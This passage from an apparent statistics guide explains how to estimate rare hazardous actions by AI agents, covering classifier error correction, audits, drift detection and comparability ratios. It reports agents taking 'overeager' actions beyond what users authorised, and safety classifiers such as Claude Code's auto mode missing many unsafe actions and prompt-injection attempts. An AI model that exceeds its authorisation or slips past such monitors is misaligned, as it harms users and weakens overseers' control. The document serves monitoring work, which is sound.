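Averaging several people's estimates improved accuracy more dependably. In the second round, six of the eight groups were more accurate than three-quarters of the individuals. Groups of five to nine did as well as all 58 people combined, and neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted accuracy. A developer therefore gains little by searching for the single best expert.

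Two of the reef questions proved ambiguous even after review by the agencies that collected the data. The researchers could never score a third, on stranded turtles, because the method of collecting and reporting the data changed during the study. A developer that changed its telemetry before checking a hazard forecast would be unable to score that forecast either.

None of this shows that experts are good at estimating rare hazards. *Is expert opinion reliable when estimating transition probabilities?*, a study of liver disease in Egypt, found that experts overestimated most when the true probability was around 1%, and sometimes 0.1%. The cloud agent's hazard is in that range. Asking experts for a count out of 10,000 may help them think about such small numbers, and the guidelines surveyed in *Review of SEE guidelines* include frequencies among their recommended formats. But if all the experts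 overestimate, averaging their estimates won't remove the error.

### Rewriting "one task in 200"

The experts' original estimate for the cloud agent was equivalent to 50 tasks per 10,000. A question that telemetry could settle would read:

> A session ends after 30 minutes without activity. Of the first 10,000 sessions customers start with version 1 of the agent after launch, excluding test accounts, in how many would trained reviewers with the full logs answer "yes" to "unauthorised deletion possible", using version 1 of the codebook?

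The question is about the reviewers' verdict because experts would otherwise have to predict the classifier's mistakes as well as the agent's situations. A classifier can label all 10,000 sessions, and reviewers can check enough of its labels to correct the total, so people don't need to read every session. If any answers are "cannot tell", the result is a range.

If reviewers confirmed the 16 hazardous sessions among the 4,000 in the telemetry and found no others, the rate would be 40 per 10,000 sessions, with a 95% confidence interval of about 23 to 65. The new panel's estimate of 35 and the original estimate of 50 would both fall within that interval. But the original estimate's agreement would mean little if those experts had been thinking of server shutdowns, or of tasks that each took three sessions.

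## Correcting counts for classifier errors

The telemetry matched the experts' estimates, assuming reviewers had confirmed all 16 flagged sessions. If nobody has reviewed them, all 16 could be false alarms, because a classifier that wrongly flags 0.4% of harmless sessions would flag about 16 out of 4,000 even if none were hazardous. A short formula corrects for this, but it requires the classifier's error rates, which can differ a great deal between sources.

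### The Rogan-Gladen correction

A classifier's sensitivity (Se) is the share of hazardous sessions that it flags. Its specificity (Sp) is the share of harmless sessions that it leaves unflagged. Let $\pi$ be the true share of hazardous sessions and $f$ the share that the classifier flags. Some flags are correct and the rest are false alarms, so

$$f = \text{Se}\,\pi + (1-\text{Sp})(1-\pi) = (\text{Se}+\text{Sp}-1)\,\pi + (1-\text{Sp})$$

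Solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi = \frac{f + \text{Sp} - 1}{\text{Se} + \text{Sp} - 1}$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical screening in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978).

Suppose the cloud agent's classifier flags 500 of 100,000 sessions, or 0.5%, with a specificity of 99.6% and a sensitivity of 83%. The true share is 0.001 / 0.826, or about 0.12%, which is 121 hazardous sessions. The classifier caught 100 of them, and the other 400 flags, four in every five, are false. For the training set where hazardous sessions make up 6%, correcting the share lowers the importance weight from 0.083 to 0.020.

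The result depends heavily on the specificity. If it is 99.5%, the estimate falls to zero, because harmless sessions would produce all 500 flags. At 99.7% the estimate doubles from 0.12% to 0.24%, and at 99.4% it is negative. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues point out in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that an impossible estimate means the assumed error rates don't fit the observed share. Sensitivity matters much less here. Lowering it from 83% to 70% only raises the estimate from 0.12% to 0.14%.

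Measuring specificity precisely enough takes many labels. If reviewers check 10,000 harmless sessions and find that the classifier flagged 40, the 95% confidence interval for its specificity is about 99.46% to 99.71%. The corrected share could then range from zero to 0.26%.

Edwards and colleagues give a medical example of the same problem. A rapid HIV test was positive for 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%). The correction lowers this to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four-fifths of the variance comes from estimating specificity on only 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive.

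False alarms can also far outnumber real attacks. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) searched GitHub for text meant to give hidden instructions to coding agents. A classifier labelled 1,019 items as attacks, but reviewers confirmed only 32 of them and found 11 more under a different label. The raw count was therefore about 24 times the confirmed total of 43.

### Why error rates do not carry over

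Anthropic has published unusually detailed error rates for the classifier that Claude Code's auto mode uses to block tool calls it rates as too risky. In the first tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless calls among 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees. It missed 17% of 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised, and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send out confidential data.

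The 17% is about 9 actions out of 52, so its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 8% to 30%. Another reason for caution is that Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The set therefore excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to detect.

The 0.4% false-alarm rate is also uncertain, because Anthropic doesn't explain how it determined which of the 10,000 calls were harmless. If 10 of the roughly 40 blocked calls were actually dangerous, the rate would be 0.3%. A change of that size doubled the corrected share for the cloud agent.

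An error rate also applies only to the unit it was measured on. Anthropic's 0.4% is a rate per call. If the mistakes were independent, a session of 25 calls would have a 9.5% chance of at least one false alarm. A developer who used 99.6% in the formula as the specificity for sessions would get a badly wrong answer.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent test from spring 2026, found a far higher miss rate. The test used 128 prompts about routine server work, such as cancelling old jobs or restarting a service. An agent in auto mode attempted 253 actions that would change something. Of these, 142 were unsafe, and auto mode allowed 115 of the unsafe actions, or 81%.

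The cases were very different from Anthropic's. Ji and colleagues wrote prompts that were often vague about what the user wanted, and placed forbidden targets next to similar permitted ones. More than half of the actions were unsafe. The 81% figure also includes 93 actions of a kind that the classifier by design doesn't review, so every unsafe action among them counted as a miss. Among the 160 actions it did review, the classifier missed 64 of 91 unsafe ones (70%) and blocked 22 of 69 safe ones (32%).

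The two sets also used different standards for labels. In Anthropic's set, an action counted as overeager because someone had objected to it. Ji and colleagues used a written rule that specified which targets each prompt authorised, based on details such as the owner and the ticket number. Claude Opus compared each action with the rule, and a person who checked 50 of its labels agreed with 44. If an action broke the rule but no user would have minded, it would count as unsafe in this test but would probably never enter Anthropic's set. As with strict and lenient labels, the choice of standard can change the error rate even if the classifier stays the same. Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their rates directly with the 17%, and attribute the gap to the different workload.

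In August 2026, Anthropic reported a larger test in which it hired 1,053 people for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Auto mode blocked 937 of the commands, or 89%, while the people blocked 143, or 13.6%. In a separate exercise with synthetic attacks, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic warns that the 7% is not the miss rate on real traffic.

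| Dangerous cases | Missed | Miss rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 real overeager actions | 9 | 17% | 8% to 30% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 57 | 5.7% | 4% to 7% |
| 142 unsafe actions on ambiguous tasks | 115 | 81% | 74% to 87% |
| 1,053 planted commands | 116 | 11% | 9% to 13% |

Anthropic also revised the classifier during these months, so the rows may come from different versions. Still, sampling error can't explain a range from 6% to 81%. None of these rates is safe to use for another company's agent, or even for Claude Code's customers if their work differs from that of Anthropic's staff.

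The correction fails for some sources. Its denominator, Se + Sp − 1 (Youden's J), is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one whose flags carry no information. Anthropic's first figures for real actions give a J of 0.83. In the test by Ji and colleagues, the classifier blocked 30% of the unsafe actions it reviewed and 32% of the safe ones. That gives a J of about −0.02, so no formula can recover the number of unsafe actions from its flags.

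Reusing error rates can also reverse a comparison between two models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a test in which Google's Gemma 3 12B answered 4.8 percentage points more biology questions correctly than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. A third model judged the answers, and its raw grades put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Applying one set of error rates to both models widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. The judge's J was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's.

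Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, along with the difference and its confidence interval. A small difference is reassuring but doesn't guarantee a sound comparison. On mathematics questions, where the interval for the difference in J included zero, the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind when it was 0.3 points ahead. A developer comparing hazardous actions by an old and a new agent faces the same risk. OpenAI faced it when it used one monitor for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol.

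### Auditing flagged and unflagged sessions

It is safer to measure the classifier's mistakes separately in the pilot, the simulation and the telemetry. In each source, reviewers read a random sample of flagged sessions and a random sample of unflagged ones, without seeing the classifier's labels. The developer then weights each result by the size of its group:

$$\hat\pi = W_F\,h_F + W_U\,h_U$$

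Here $W_F$ and $W_U$ are the shares of all sessions that are flagged and unflagged, and $h_F$ and $h_U$ are the hazardous shares that reviewers find in the two samples. Statisticians call this a stratified estimator, and the groups strata. With more groups, the estimate is the sum of $W_j h_j$ over all of them, and its variance is approximately

$$\sum_j \frac{W_j^2\,h_j(1-h_j)}{n_j}$$

where $n_j$ is the number of sessions that reviewers read in group $j$.

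Suppose reviewers read 200 of the cloud agent's 500 flagged sessions and find that 40 (20%) are hazardous. Flagged sessions make up 0.5% of all sessions, so they contribute 0.5% × 20% = 0.1% to the estimated overall rate of hazardous sessions. The reviewers also read 2,000 of the 99,500 unflagged sessions and find no hazardous ones.

The other 97,500 sessions could include hazardous ones even though none were found in the sample of 2,000. If a share $r$ of them were hazardous, the chance of finding none in $n$ random sessions would be $(1-r)^n$. This falls to 5% when $r$ is about $3/n$, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. For $n$ above 30, the rule gives the upper limit of the 95% confidence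 interval.

For the cloud agent, the limit is 3 / 2,000, or 0.15%. At that limit, about 149 unflagged sessions would be hazardous, more than the estimated 100 among the flagged ones. The overall rate of hazardous sessions could be anywhere from 0.1% to 0.25%, before allowing for sampling error in the flagged group.

The rule assumes independent cases. In another test that Anthropic reported in August, none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in auto mode. The rule gives an upper limit of 0.4% on the success rate, but the 720 attempts were ten runs of each of 72 scenarios. If runs of the same scenario nearly always end the same way, the effective sample size is closer to 72 and the limit is about 4%. The result also shows little about what the classifier added, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models without auto mode succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average,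 or less than once in 720 attempts.

*AgentTorrent* (2026), a dataset of files that developers write for coding agents, provides an example of checking both groups. Agents running Claude Opus 5.5 labelled samples of the detected files and found that nearly all the detections were correct. Among 200 repositories with no detections, one contained a file that the search had missed, a rate of 0.5% (95% interval from almost zero to about 2.8%). In a very large collection, even a 0.5% rate could mean many missed files.

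### Reading fewer harmless sessions

When reviewers audit unflagged sessions, they spend most of their time reading harmless work. A screen can reduce this reading if it removes only sessions that cannot contain the hazard. The earlier screen meets that condition because it keeps every session in which the agent can delete something. It kept 500 of the 4,000 pilot sessions. If the proportion is the same in the telemetry, it will keep 12,500 of the 100,000 sessions, and reviewers can skip the other 87,500.

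Suppose all 500 flagged sessions are among the 12,500. Reviewers can then draw their 2,000 unflagged sessions from the remaining 12,000. If they find three hazardous ones, the unflagged group contributes 12% × 0.15% = 0.018%. The total is 0.118%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.08% to 0.15%. The Rogan-Gladen correction with 10,000 labelled harmless sessions gives a much wider range, from zero to 0.26%.

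*Counting the Uncounted* (2026) uses a similar approach to find mentions of pregnancy and fetal harm in police crash reports. When prevalence is near one in a thousand, almost any imperfection in specificity makes the corrected count meaningless, so the researchers applied the Rogan-Gladen correction only to reports that had passed an initial screen. Among the screened reports that people checked, prevalence was 78%.

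A screen that can wrongly remove hazardous sessions should also be audited. For the cloud agent, that would mean checking whether the permission records are correct for some of the 87,500 excluded sessions.

The developer can also group sessions by the classifier's confidence and read more of the doubtful ones. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) notes that this works even if the confidence scores are wrong, because the estimate requires only sampling randomly within each group and using the correct group sizes. Poor scores only make the estimate less precise.

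The method requires that reviewers can read any session the random draw selects. If privacy rules restrict reviewers to customers who agreed to share their data, the estimate covers only those customers. The developer can report how the other customers' work differs but can't assume the hazard is equally common in that work.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference starts with the classifier's labels for every session and uses one random audit to estimate how much the classifier overcounts. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the formula for yes-or-no labels:

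$$\hat\pi = f - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat Y_j - Y_j)$$

Here $m$ is the number of audited sessions, $\hat Y_j$ is 1 if the classifier flagged session $j$, and $Y_j$ is 1 if reviewers judge it hazardous. Suppose the classifier flagged 10 of 2,000 audited sessions, and reviewers judge two of those 10 hazardous and none of the others. The average overcount is 8 / 2,000, or 0.4%, so the estimate is 0.5% − 0.4% = 0.1%.

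This method requires no assumption about the kinds of mistakes the classifier makes, but the audited sessions must be a random sample of the source. Chen and colleagues prove that, when they are, the method is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) prefer the Rogan-Gladen correction when the audited sample comes from a different population than the sessions being counted (*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*). Suppose the developer audits telemetry, where 0.12% of sessions are hazardous, and applies the result to a simulation where 6% are. If the classifier has a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 99.6% in both, it flags 5.36% of the simulated sessions. Prediction-powered inference subtracts the overcount measured in the telemetry, 0.38 percentage points, and gets 5.0%. The Rogan-Gladen correction gives the correct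 figure, 6%. But if the error rates differ between the telemetry and the simulation, as they did between the tests of auto mode, both methods can fail.

A refined version called PPI++ adjusts how much weight the classifier gets:

$$\hat\pi = h + \lambda\,(f - f_m)$$

where $h$ is the hazardous share in the audited sample and $f_m$ is the share of that sample that the classifier flagged. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 ignores the classifier, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary prediction-powered inference. For the cloud agent, the most precise value is about 0.2, because only one flag in five is real.

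With the error rates from the running example, 2,200 human labels would give the following precision for a true share of 0.12%:

| Use of the labels | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Random audit that ignores the classifier | 0.07 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.14 |
| PPI++ | 0.07 |
| 200 flagged and 2,000 unflagged sessions | 0.04 |
| The same, with unflagged sessions screened first | 0.02 |

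Ordinary prediction-powered inference does worse than ignoring the classifier because false alarms outnumber real cases, and each false alarm in the sample adds noise. PPI++ avoids that problem but does little better than ignoring the classifier. For a hazard this rare, the classifier is mainly useful for directing reviewers to likely cases.

Lee and colleagues found something similar for the Rogan-Gladen correction. They tested how well seven language models could judge which of two chatbot replies people preferred. For every judge, correcting its verdicts with a given number of human labels gave a less precise estimate of the rate than using those labels alone. With the best judges, the corrected estimate was almost as precise, and on an easier set of comparisons a judge was accurate enough to make the correction worthwhile.

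The standard errors in the table also rely on approximations that work poorly for very small counts. A random audit of 2,200 sessions would typically contain only two or three hazardous ones, and could easily contain none. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) therefore recommends reading more of the records where mistakes seem likely and weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026), which uses a model to choose which records people label, reports that its confidence intervals contained the true value far less often than they should have on one dataset of rare events. A developer should test any such method on simulated data with the same low prevalence before trusting its intervals.

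The intervals also need to account for similarities between records. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made the same point. It applied the Rogan-Gladen correction and calculated the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole papers rather than individual pairs. For an agent, the equivalent is resampling whole customers, since one customer's badly organised storage could account for many hazardous sessions. The study acknowledges assuming that error rates measured on 164 pairs held for all 65,704.

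### When the auditors disagree

All these methods treat the reviewers' labels as correct. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that people agree or have a procedure for settling disputes. But human decisions can be unreliable. Testers hired by Anthropic blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They were doing a coding job and didn't know what the study was measuring, so careful auditors should do much better. A user's click on "approve" in the telemetry, however, is not good evidence that an action was safe.

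Careful readers also disagree, often about the same records that are hard for the classifier to label. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared language models with human labellers across 14 studies. The models agreed with the labellers much less often on texts that divided the labellers, and also disagreed more with one another. Some of what looks like classifier error may therefore come from an unclear record or codebook.

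The developer should have two people label each audited session independently, then report the estimate both with and without the disputed sessions counted as hazardous. Suppose that, of the 200 flagged sessions, both reviewers call 30 hazardous and disagree about 20. Of the 2,000 unflagged sessions from the screened group, both call one hazardous and disagree about four. The prevalence is then 0.08% if no disputed sessions count and 0.16% if they all do. This range is about as wide as the one from sampling error, and reading more sessions won't reduce it.

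A third reviewer should start with disputes over unflagged sessions, because each unflagged session in the sample represents six sessions in the telemetry, while each flagged one represents 2.5. Without the screen, each unflagged session would represent about 50.

If nobody's labels are reliable enough to treat as correct, a developer can try to estimate each labeller's error rates from the pattern of agreement between them. Three labellers who answer yes or no can produce eight combinations of answers, whose shares must add up to 1, so the data provide seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns: the prevalence and each labeller's sensitivity and specificity. If the labellers do better than chance and make their mistakes independently, the seven numbers are enough to solve for all the unknowns. Two labellers provide only three numbers for five unknowns, which isn't enough.

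The independence assumption is hard to satisfy. If two labellers each wrongly flag 1% of harmless sessions and their mistakes are independent, they will both wrongly flag only 0.01%. But if the same out-of-date owner tags mislead them both, they could both wrongly flag the same 1%, which is eight times the true prevalence in the example. Their agreement would then look like strong evidence that the hazard is common.

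Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, relax the assumption to allow labellers to share a source of error, as long as the analysis includes a measurable feature of the text that captures it, such as length or difficulty. They suggest using models from different families with varied prompts, and show how to test the assumption with a fourth labeller. For the cloud agent, the analysis could include the age of each owner tag.

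*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) drops the independence assumption entirely because language models share much of their training data and methods. Without that assumption, the labels determine only a range for the prevalence, and its width depends on what the developer can establish about each labeller's error rates. For a rare hazard, the range may well include zero, so a few hundred careful human labels are usually more useful than several additional models.

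## Keeping counts comparable when categories or classifiers change

An audit measures the errors of one version of a classifier under one version of the codebook. Both will probably change over a year or two, since a provider may update the grading model and labellers may ask for a new rule. The agent and customers' work also change, and a shift in monthly rates looks much the same on a chart whichever of these caused it.

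### Four changes that look alike in a chart

Suppose the classifier flags 0.40% of the cloud agent's sessions in May and 0.60% in June. In between, the provider updated the classifier's model, the developer added a rule to the codebook, more customers moved to shared storage, and a new version of the agent launched. Each change has its own test, which varies one thing and holds the others fixed:

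| Change | Test |
|---|---|
| Classifier's model or prompt | Regrade a fixed set of records under the same definitions |
| Definitions | Apply the old and new codebooks to the same records with the same model |
| Traffic | Start one version of the agent from both months' openings |
| Agent's behaviour | Start both versions of the agent from the same openings |

The first two tests require only stored records. The other two require replays like those in Deployment Simulation.

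With complete logs, the developer can split the rise into steps. Suppose the rate of flagged sessions rose from 0.40% in May to 0.60% in June. The new classifier flags 0.44% of May's sessions under the old codebook and 0.50% under the new one. The developer then replays the old agent from the openings of June's sessions, and the new classifier and codebook flag 0.60% of the replays, the same rate as for the new agent. If the replays are realistic, half of the rise came from the changes in measurement, half from changes in customers' work and none from the new agent. The split can depend on the order of the steps. For example, a new rule about shared storage would add more flags in June's traffic than in May's.

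OpenAI's rates, as noted earlier, typically varied more under one model than between models, so a change at a launch may not be due to the new model, though people tend to blame the launch because they know its date. Williams and colleagues found the reverse for the largest variations, above the 75th percentile, so a big jump at a launch is better evidence about the new model than a small jump. A developer should compare a new agent's rates with several weeks of the old agent's rates, not just the last week.

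### Classifiers that change without notice

Williams and colleagues could recompute GPT-5's old failure rates because they knew that OpenAI's graders had changed. A developer whose classifier runs on another company's servers may never find out that it has changed.

Classifier drift is a change over time in how a classifier labels the same kind of record. The Perspective API, a hosted classifier for toxic text, is a well-documented case. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues (2023) used it to rescore about 99,000 text fragments that other researchers had scored before September 2020. The API had originally labelled 21,744 of them toxic, but in February 2023 it labelled 11,676 toxic. Some of its updates appear to have come without formal notice.

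The change also affected comparisons between language models. HELM, a public benchmark, had used scores from different dates to rank 37 models by how often they produced toxic text. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same outputs, one OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd.

Newer hosted models change too. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues monitored 189 model endpoints (addresses where software sends requests) for more than four months. Every hour, they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities it returned for the next token (a small unit of text). These probabilities fluctuate even when the model stays the same, so the researchers looked for shifts far outside an endpoint's usual range.

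They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and whose users might expect more stability. None occurred on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, but with only 6.9 endpoint-years of data, the true rate could still be about 0.4 a year. No provider confirmed the details of a change. The test also can't show whether a change affects hazard labels, since it detects differences as small as one step of further training. It is most useful as a cheap way to notice that a model may have changed. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year per endpoint, though many endpoints don't return the probabilities the test needs.

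Bugs can have the same effect as updates. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites routing errors at Anthropic in August 2025 that affected up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 without any change to the interface.

Labels can also vary from one request to the next. Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026), in *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, had models classify sentences from British party manifestos 100 times each through a service that passes requests to different hosting companies. Depending on the model, 26% to 92% of sentences received the same label every time, even on settings meant to remove randomness. When the researchers ran the models on their own hardware, the labels were perfectly reproducible.

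### What 500 reference cases can detect

A developer can isolate classifier drift by regularly regrading a reference set, a fixed collection of records with settled human labels. Changes in traffic or in the agent can't affect the results because the records stay the same.

Suppose the set contains 500 hazardous sessions and the classifier originally flagged 415 of them, a sensitivity of 83%. If the developer treats the old and new results as two independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

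$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.83 \times 0.17}{500}} \approx 0.024$$

An observed fall has to reach about 1.96 standard errors, or roughly five percentage points, to be distinguishable from chance. A true fall of five points would go undetected about half the time. For the developer to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall, the true fall would need to be about seven points.

But both versions graded the same sessions, so the developer can compare them case by case:

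| | New version flags | New version misses |
|---|---|---|
| Old version flagged | 399 | 16 |
| Old version missed | 4 | 81 |

Sensitivity has fallen from 83% to 80.6%, about half the smallest fall that the first method could detect. Of the 20 sessions whose label changed, 16 went from flagged to missed. If changes in both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1% of the time.

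The developer should also grade the set twice with the old version to see how many labels change on their own. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), Claude models gave the same answer to identical prompts 97.5% to 98.8% of the time when retested two to four weeks later. At that rate, 6 to 13 labels in 500 would change. A GPT model retested within days gave the same answer 85.6% of the time, which would mean 72 changed labels in 500. Random changes should go about equally in both directions, so the direction of the changes matters more than their number.

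*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, proposes tracking the share of cases whose outcome changes between versions. Here that share is 20 out of 500, or 4%. *RADE* notes that a change may be an improvement, so the statistic only identifies cases for people to inspect.

A reference set also needs many harmless sessions, because the count of a rare hazard depends heavily on specificity. With 500 harmless sessions, a fall in specificity from 99.6% to 99.5% would raise expected false alarms from 2 to 2.5, a change too small to detect. With 10,000, they would rise from 40 to 50. If the new version kept the original 40 false alarms and added 10, the case-by-case comparison would show the change clearly.

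Sensitivity on a reference set doesn't measure sensitivity on live traffic, because the developer has to collect hazardous sessions wherever they turn up. Old cases also can't show whether the classifier works on a new agent, whose reasoning may reveal less than the old one's. *RADE* therefore recommends testing each update on both a permanent set and a fresh one. The people who write the classifier's prompt shouldn't tune it on either set, because that would inflate the results.

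### Testing for drift repeatedly

A developer who tests for drift every month at the usual 5% level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, because $1 - 0.95^{12}$ is about 0.46. More frequent tests raise that chance. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tried a common method that repeats a standard test after every new grade. The method raised a false alarm in 75% of simulated runs in which nothing had changed.

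Li's alternative works like a series of fair bets. Suppose the classifier normally misses 17% of the hazardous reference cases. The developer starts with a score of 1 and regrades randomly chosen cases one at a time. After each, the score is multiplied by

$$1 + \lambda\,(m - 0.17)$$

where $m$ is 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. With $\lambda = 1$, a miss multiplies the score by 1.83 and a catch by 0.83. As long as the miss rate stays at 17%, these average out to exactly 1, and the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often anyone looks. If sensitivity falls to 70%, the score typically reaches 20 after about 60 cases. For smaller falls the bets must be smaller, so Li's method adjusts $\lambda$ using the results so far.

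Li tested this method on a real change of grader, from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash. Most average scores rose by only 0.02 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 human-labelled cases and one regraded for every five new items, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. With 50 cases and one regraded for every 20 items, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

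An inadequate reference set can also lead a team to mistake a change in the grader for a change in the product. In another of Li's tests, the grader became harsher while the product stayed the same. With the smaller reference set, the system attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs, because its main alarm went off long before the reference cases showed that the grader had changed.

### Double coding and the comparability ratio

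Once a developer knows that a classifier or definition has changed, they need to convert the old counts. US health statisticians faced the same problem when they moved from the ninth to the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-9 and ICD-10), starting with deaths in 1999. They classified the same records under both systems, a method called double coding.

Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001), in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, used 1,852,671 of the 2,314,690 deaths in the United States in 1996. These already had ICD-9 codes, and the statisticians added ICD-10 codes. For each cause $i$ they calculated the comparability ratio

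$$C_i = \frac{D_{i,\text{new}}}{D_{i,\text{old}}}$$

where $D_i$ is the number of deaths assigned to that cause. Septicemia, a blood infection, went from 17,791 deaths to 21,258, a ratio of 1.1949.

*Comparability ratio*, a page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, lists the final ratios. Suicide has a ratio of 1.0022, so its trend needs almost no adjustment. The ratio is 1.5812 for Alzheimer disease and 0.6974 for influenza and pneumonia. Deaths attributed to pneumonia fell largely because the rules for choosing one underlying cause changed. ICD-10 treats pneumonia as a consequence of many more conditions, so those conditions now more often count as the cause of death. In a hazard codebook, a new rule for borderline cases could shift counts just as much.

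Multiplying the old count by the ratio makes it comparable with the new one. The Wisconsin Department of Health Services' *ICD-10/ICD-9 Comparability Ratio Table* adjusts the state's 1998 septicemia deaths to 379, compared with 376 actual deaths in 1999. Without the adjustment, deaths would have appeared to rise by almost a fifth. The table gives a 95% range of 375.3 to 382.7 for the adjusted figure, but this range reflects only the uncertainty in the ratio. A count of about 379 deaths could easily vary by 38 in either direction by chance.

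Anderson and colleagues also point out that a ratio of 1.00 can hide large, offsetting movements in and out of a category, and that the old and new categories have to cover the same things. The old list of causes combined accidents with adverse effects of medical care, while the new one separates them, so the statisticians first had to match the old codes to the new list.

The easiest records may also get coded first. Software rejected about 20% of the death records, and staff had hand-coded only 13,703 of the more than 450,000 rejects in time for the report. The statisticians published no ratio for some poorly represented causes. A developer who double-codes only sessions with clear ownership records would have a similar gap, because a change of definition is likely to matter most for disputed folders.

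CDC also warns that a national ratio may not suit particular ages, races or sexes, because causes of death differ among these groups. It has released the double-coded records so researchers can calculate ratios for the groups they study. Its *Documentation for the Public Use Multiple Cause of Death File on Comparability* describes these records.

### A comparability ratio for the cloud agent

Suppose the developer runs both the old and new classifiers on 2,000 randomly chosen sessions in which the agent could delete something. The old classifier flags 40 and the new one flags 52, a ratio of 52 / 40 = 1.3. The pilot's rate of 0.30% under the old classifier then becomes 0.30% × 1.3 = 0.39%.

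The developer should publish the full comparison as well as the ratio:

| | New version flags | New version doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Old version flags | 34 | 6 |
| Old version doesn't | 18 | 1,942 |

With these counts, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 1.05 to 1.60. The pilot's 12 cases add even more uncertainty, and combining both sources of uncertainty gives a range of about 0.2% to 0.7% for the adjusted rate. If each version had flagged 40 sessions but only 20 were flagged by both, the ratio would be 1.00, even though half of each version's flags would be on sessions the other didn't flag.

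The ratio doesn't show which version is right. The new one may catch more hazards or raise more false alarms. Reviewers can find out by reading the 24 sessions where the versions disagree, and they can estimate the true rate with the methods for correcting classifier errors.

A ratio from one source may be badly wrong for another. Suppose an upgrade raises sensitivity from 83% to 90% and specificity from 99.6% to 99.8%:

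| Source | True share | Old flags | New flags | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 6% | 5.36% | 5.59% | 1.04 |
| Telemetry | 0.12% | 0.50% | 0.31% | 0.62 |

The same upgrade raises the simulation count by 4% but cuts the telemetry count by 38%, because most of the telemetry flags were false alarms. The developer therefore needs to double-code a sample from each source.

Both sides of a comparison also need to use the same version of the classification. *The impact on relative risk estimates of inconsistencies between ICD-9 and ICD-10* used 2,296,922 deaths coded under both systems and found that the sensitivity of ICD-9 classification ranged from 0.26 to 1.00, depending on the cause of death. Mixing the systems could substantially distort a comparison between two groups if one group had a larger share of its deaths coded under ICD-9. A comparison between customers with and without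 shared storage could be distorted in the same way if most of those with shared storage joined after a new hazard classifier came into use. For importance weights, the developer has to update the hazard's share in both the training set and deployment.

### Crosswalks between category schemes

A single ratio isn't enough when categories split or merge. A crosswalk is a table that converts counts in one category scheme into counts in another. For each old category $i$, it gives the share $m_{iX}$ of records that belong in new category $X$. The new count is then

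$$N_X = \sum_i m_{iX}\,N_i$$

Suppose the cloud agent's old scheme had a category A for risky storage changes and a category B for risky server changes. The new scheme has a category X for possible unauthorised deletions. Double coding the pilot shows that 70% of A belongs in X, as does 10% of B, where shutting down a server would also erase another team's data. A source with 200 sessions in A and 100 in B would then have

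$$0.7 \times 200 + 0.1 \times 100 = 150$$

sessions in X.

Suppose the developer applies this crosswalk to customers who keep each team's storage separate. Most of their risky storage changes affect the user's own files and so belong under "deletion beyond the request". If only 30% of A belongs in X, the correct total is 60 + 10 = 70, but the crosswalk still gives 150. Its shares reflect the mix of sessions in the pilot, and the developer can't tell from the old totals that the mix is different here.

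Reviewers can catch this by relabeling 50 randomly chosen category A sessions from the new source. If the crosswalk held, they would place about 35 in X. If they placed only 15 there, the true share would probably be between 19% and 44%, and the developer should build a separate crosswalk for those customers.

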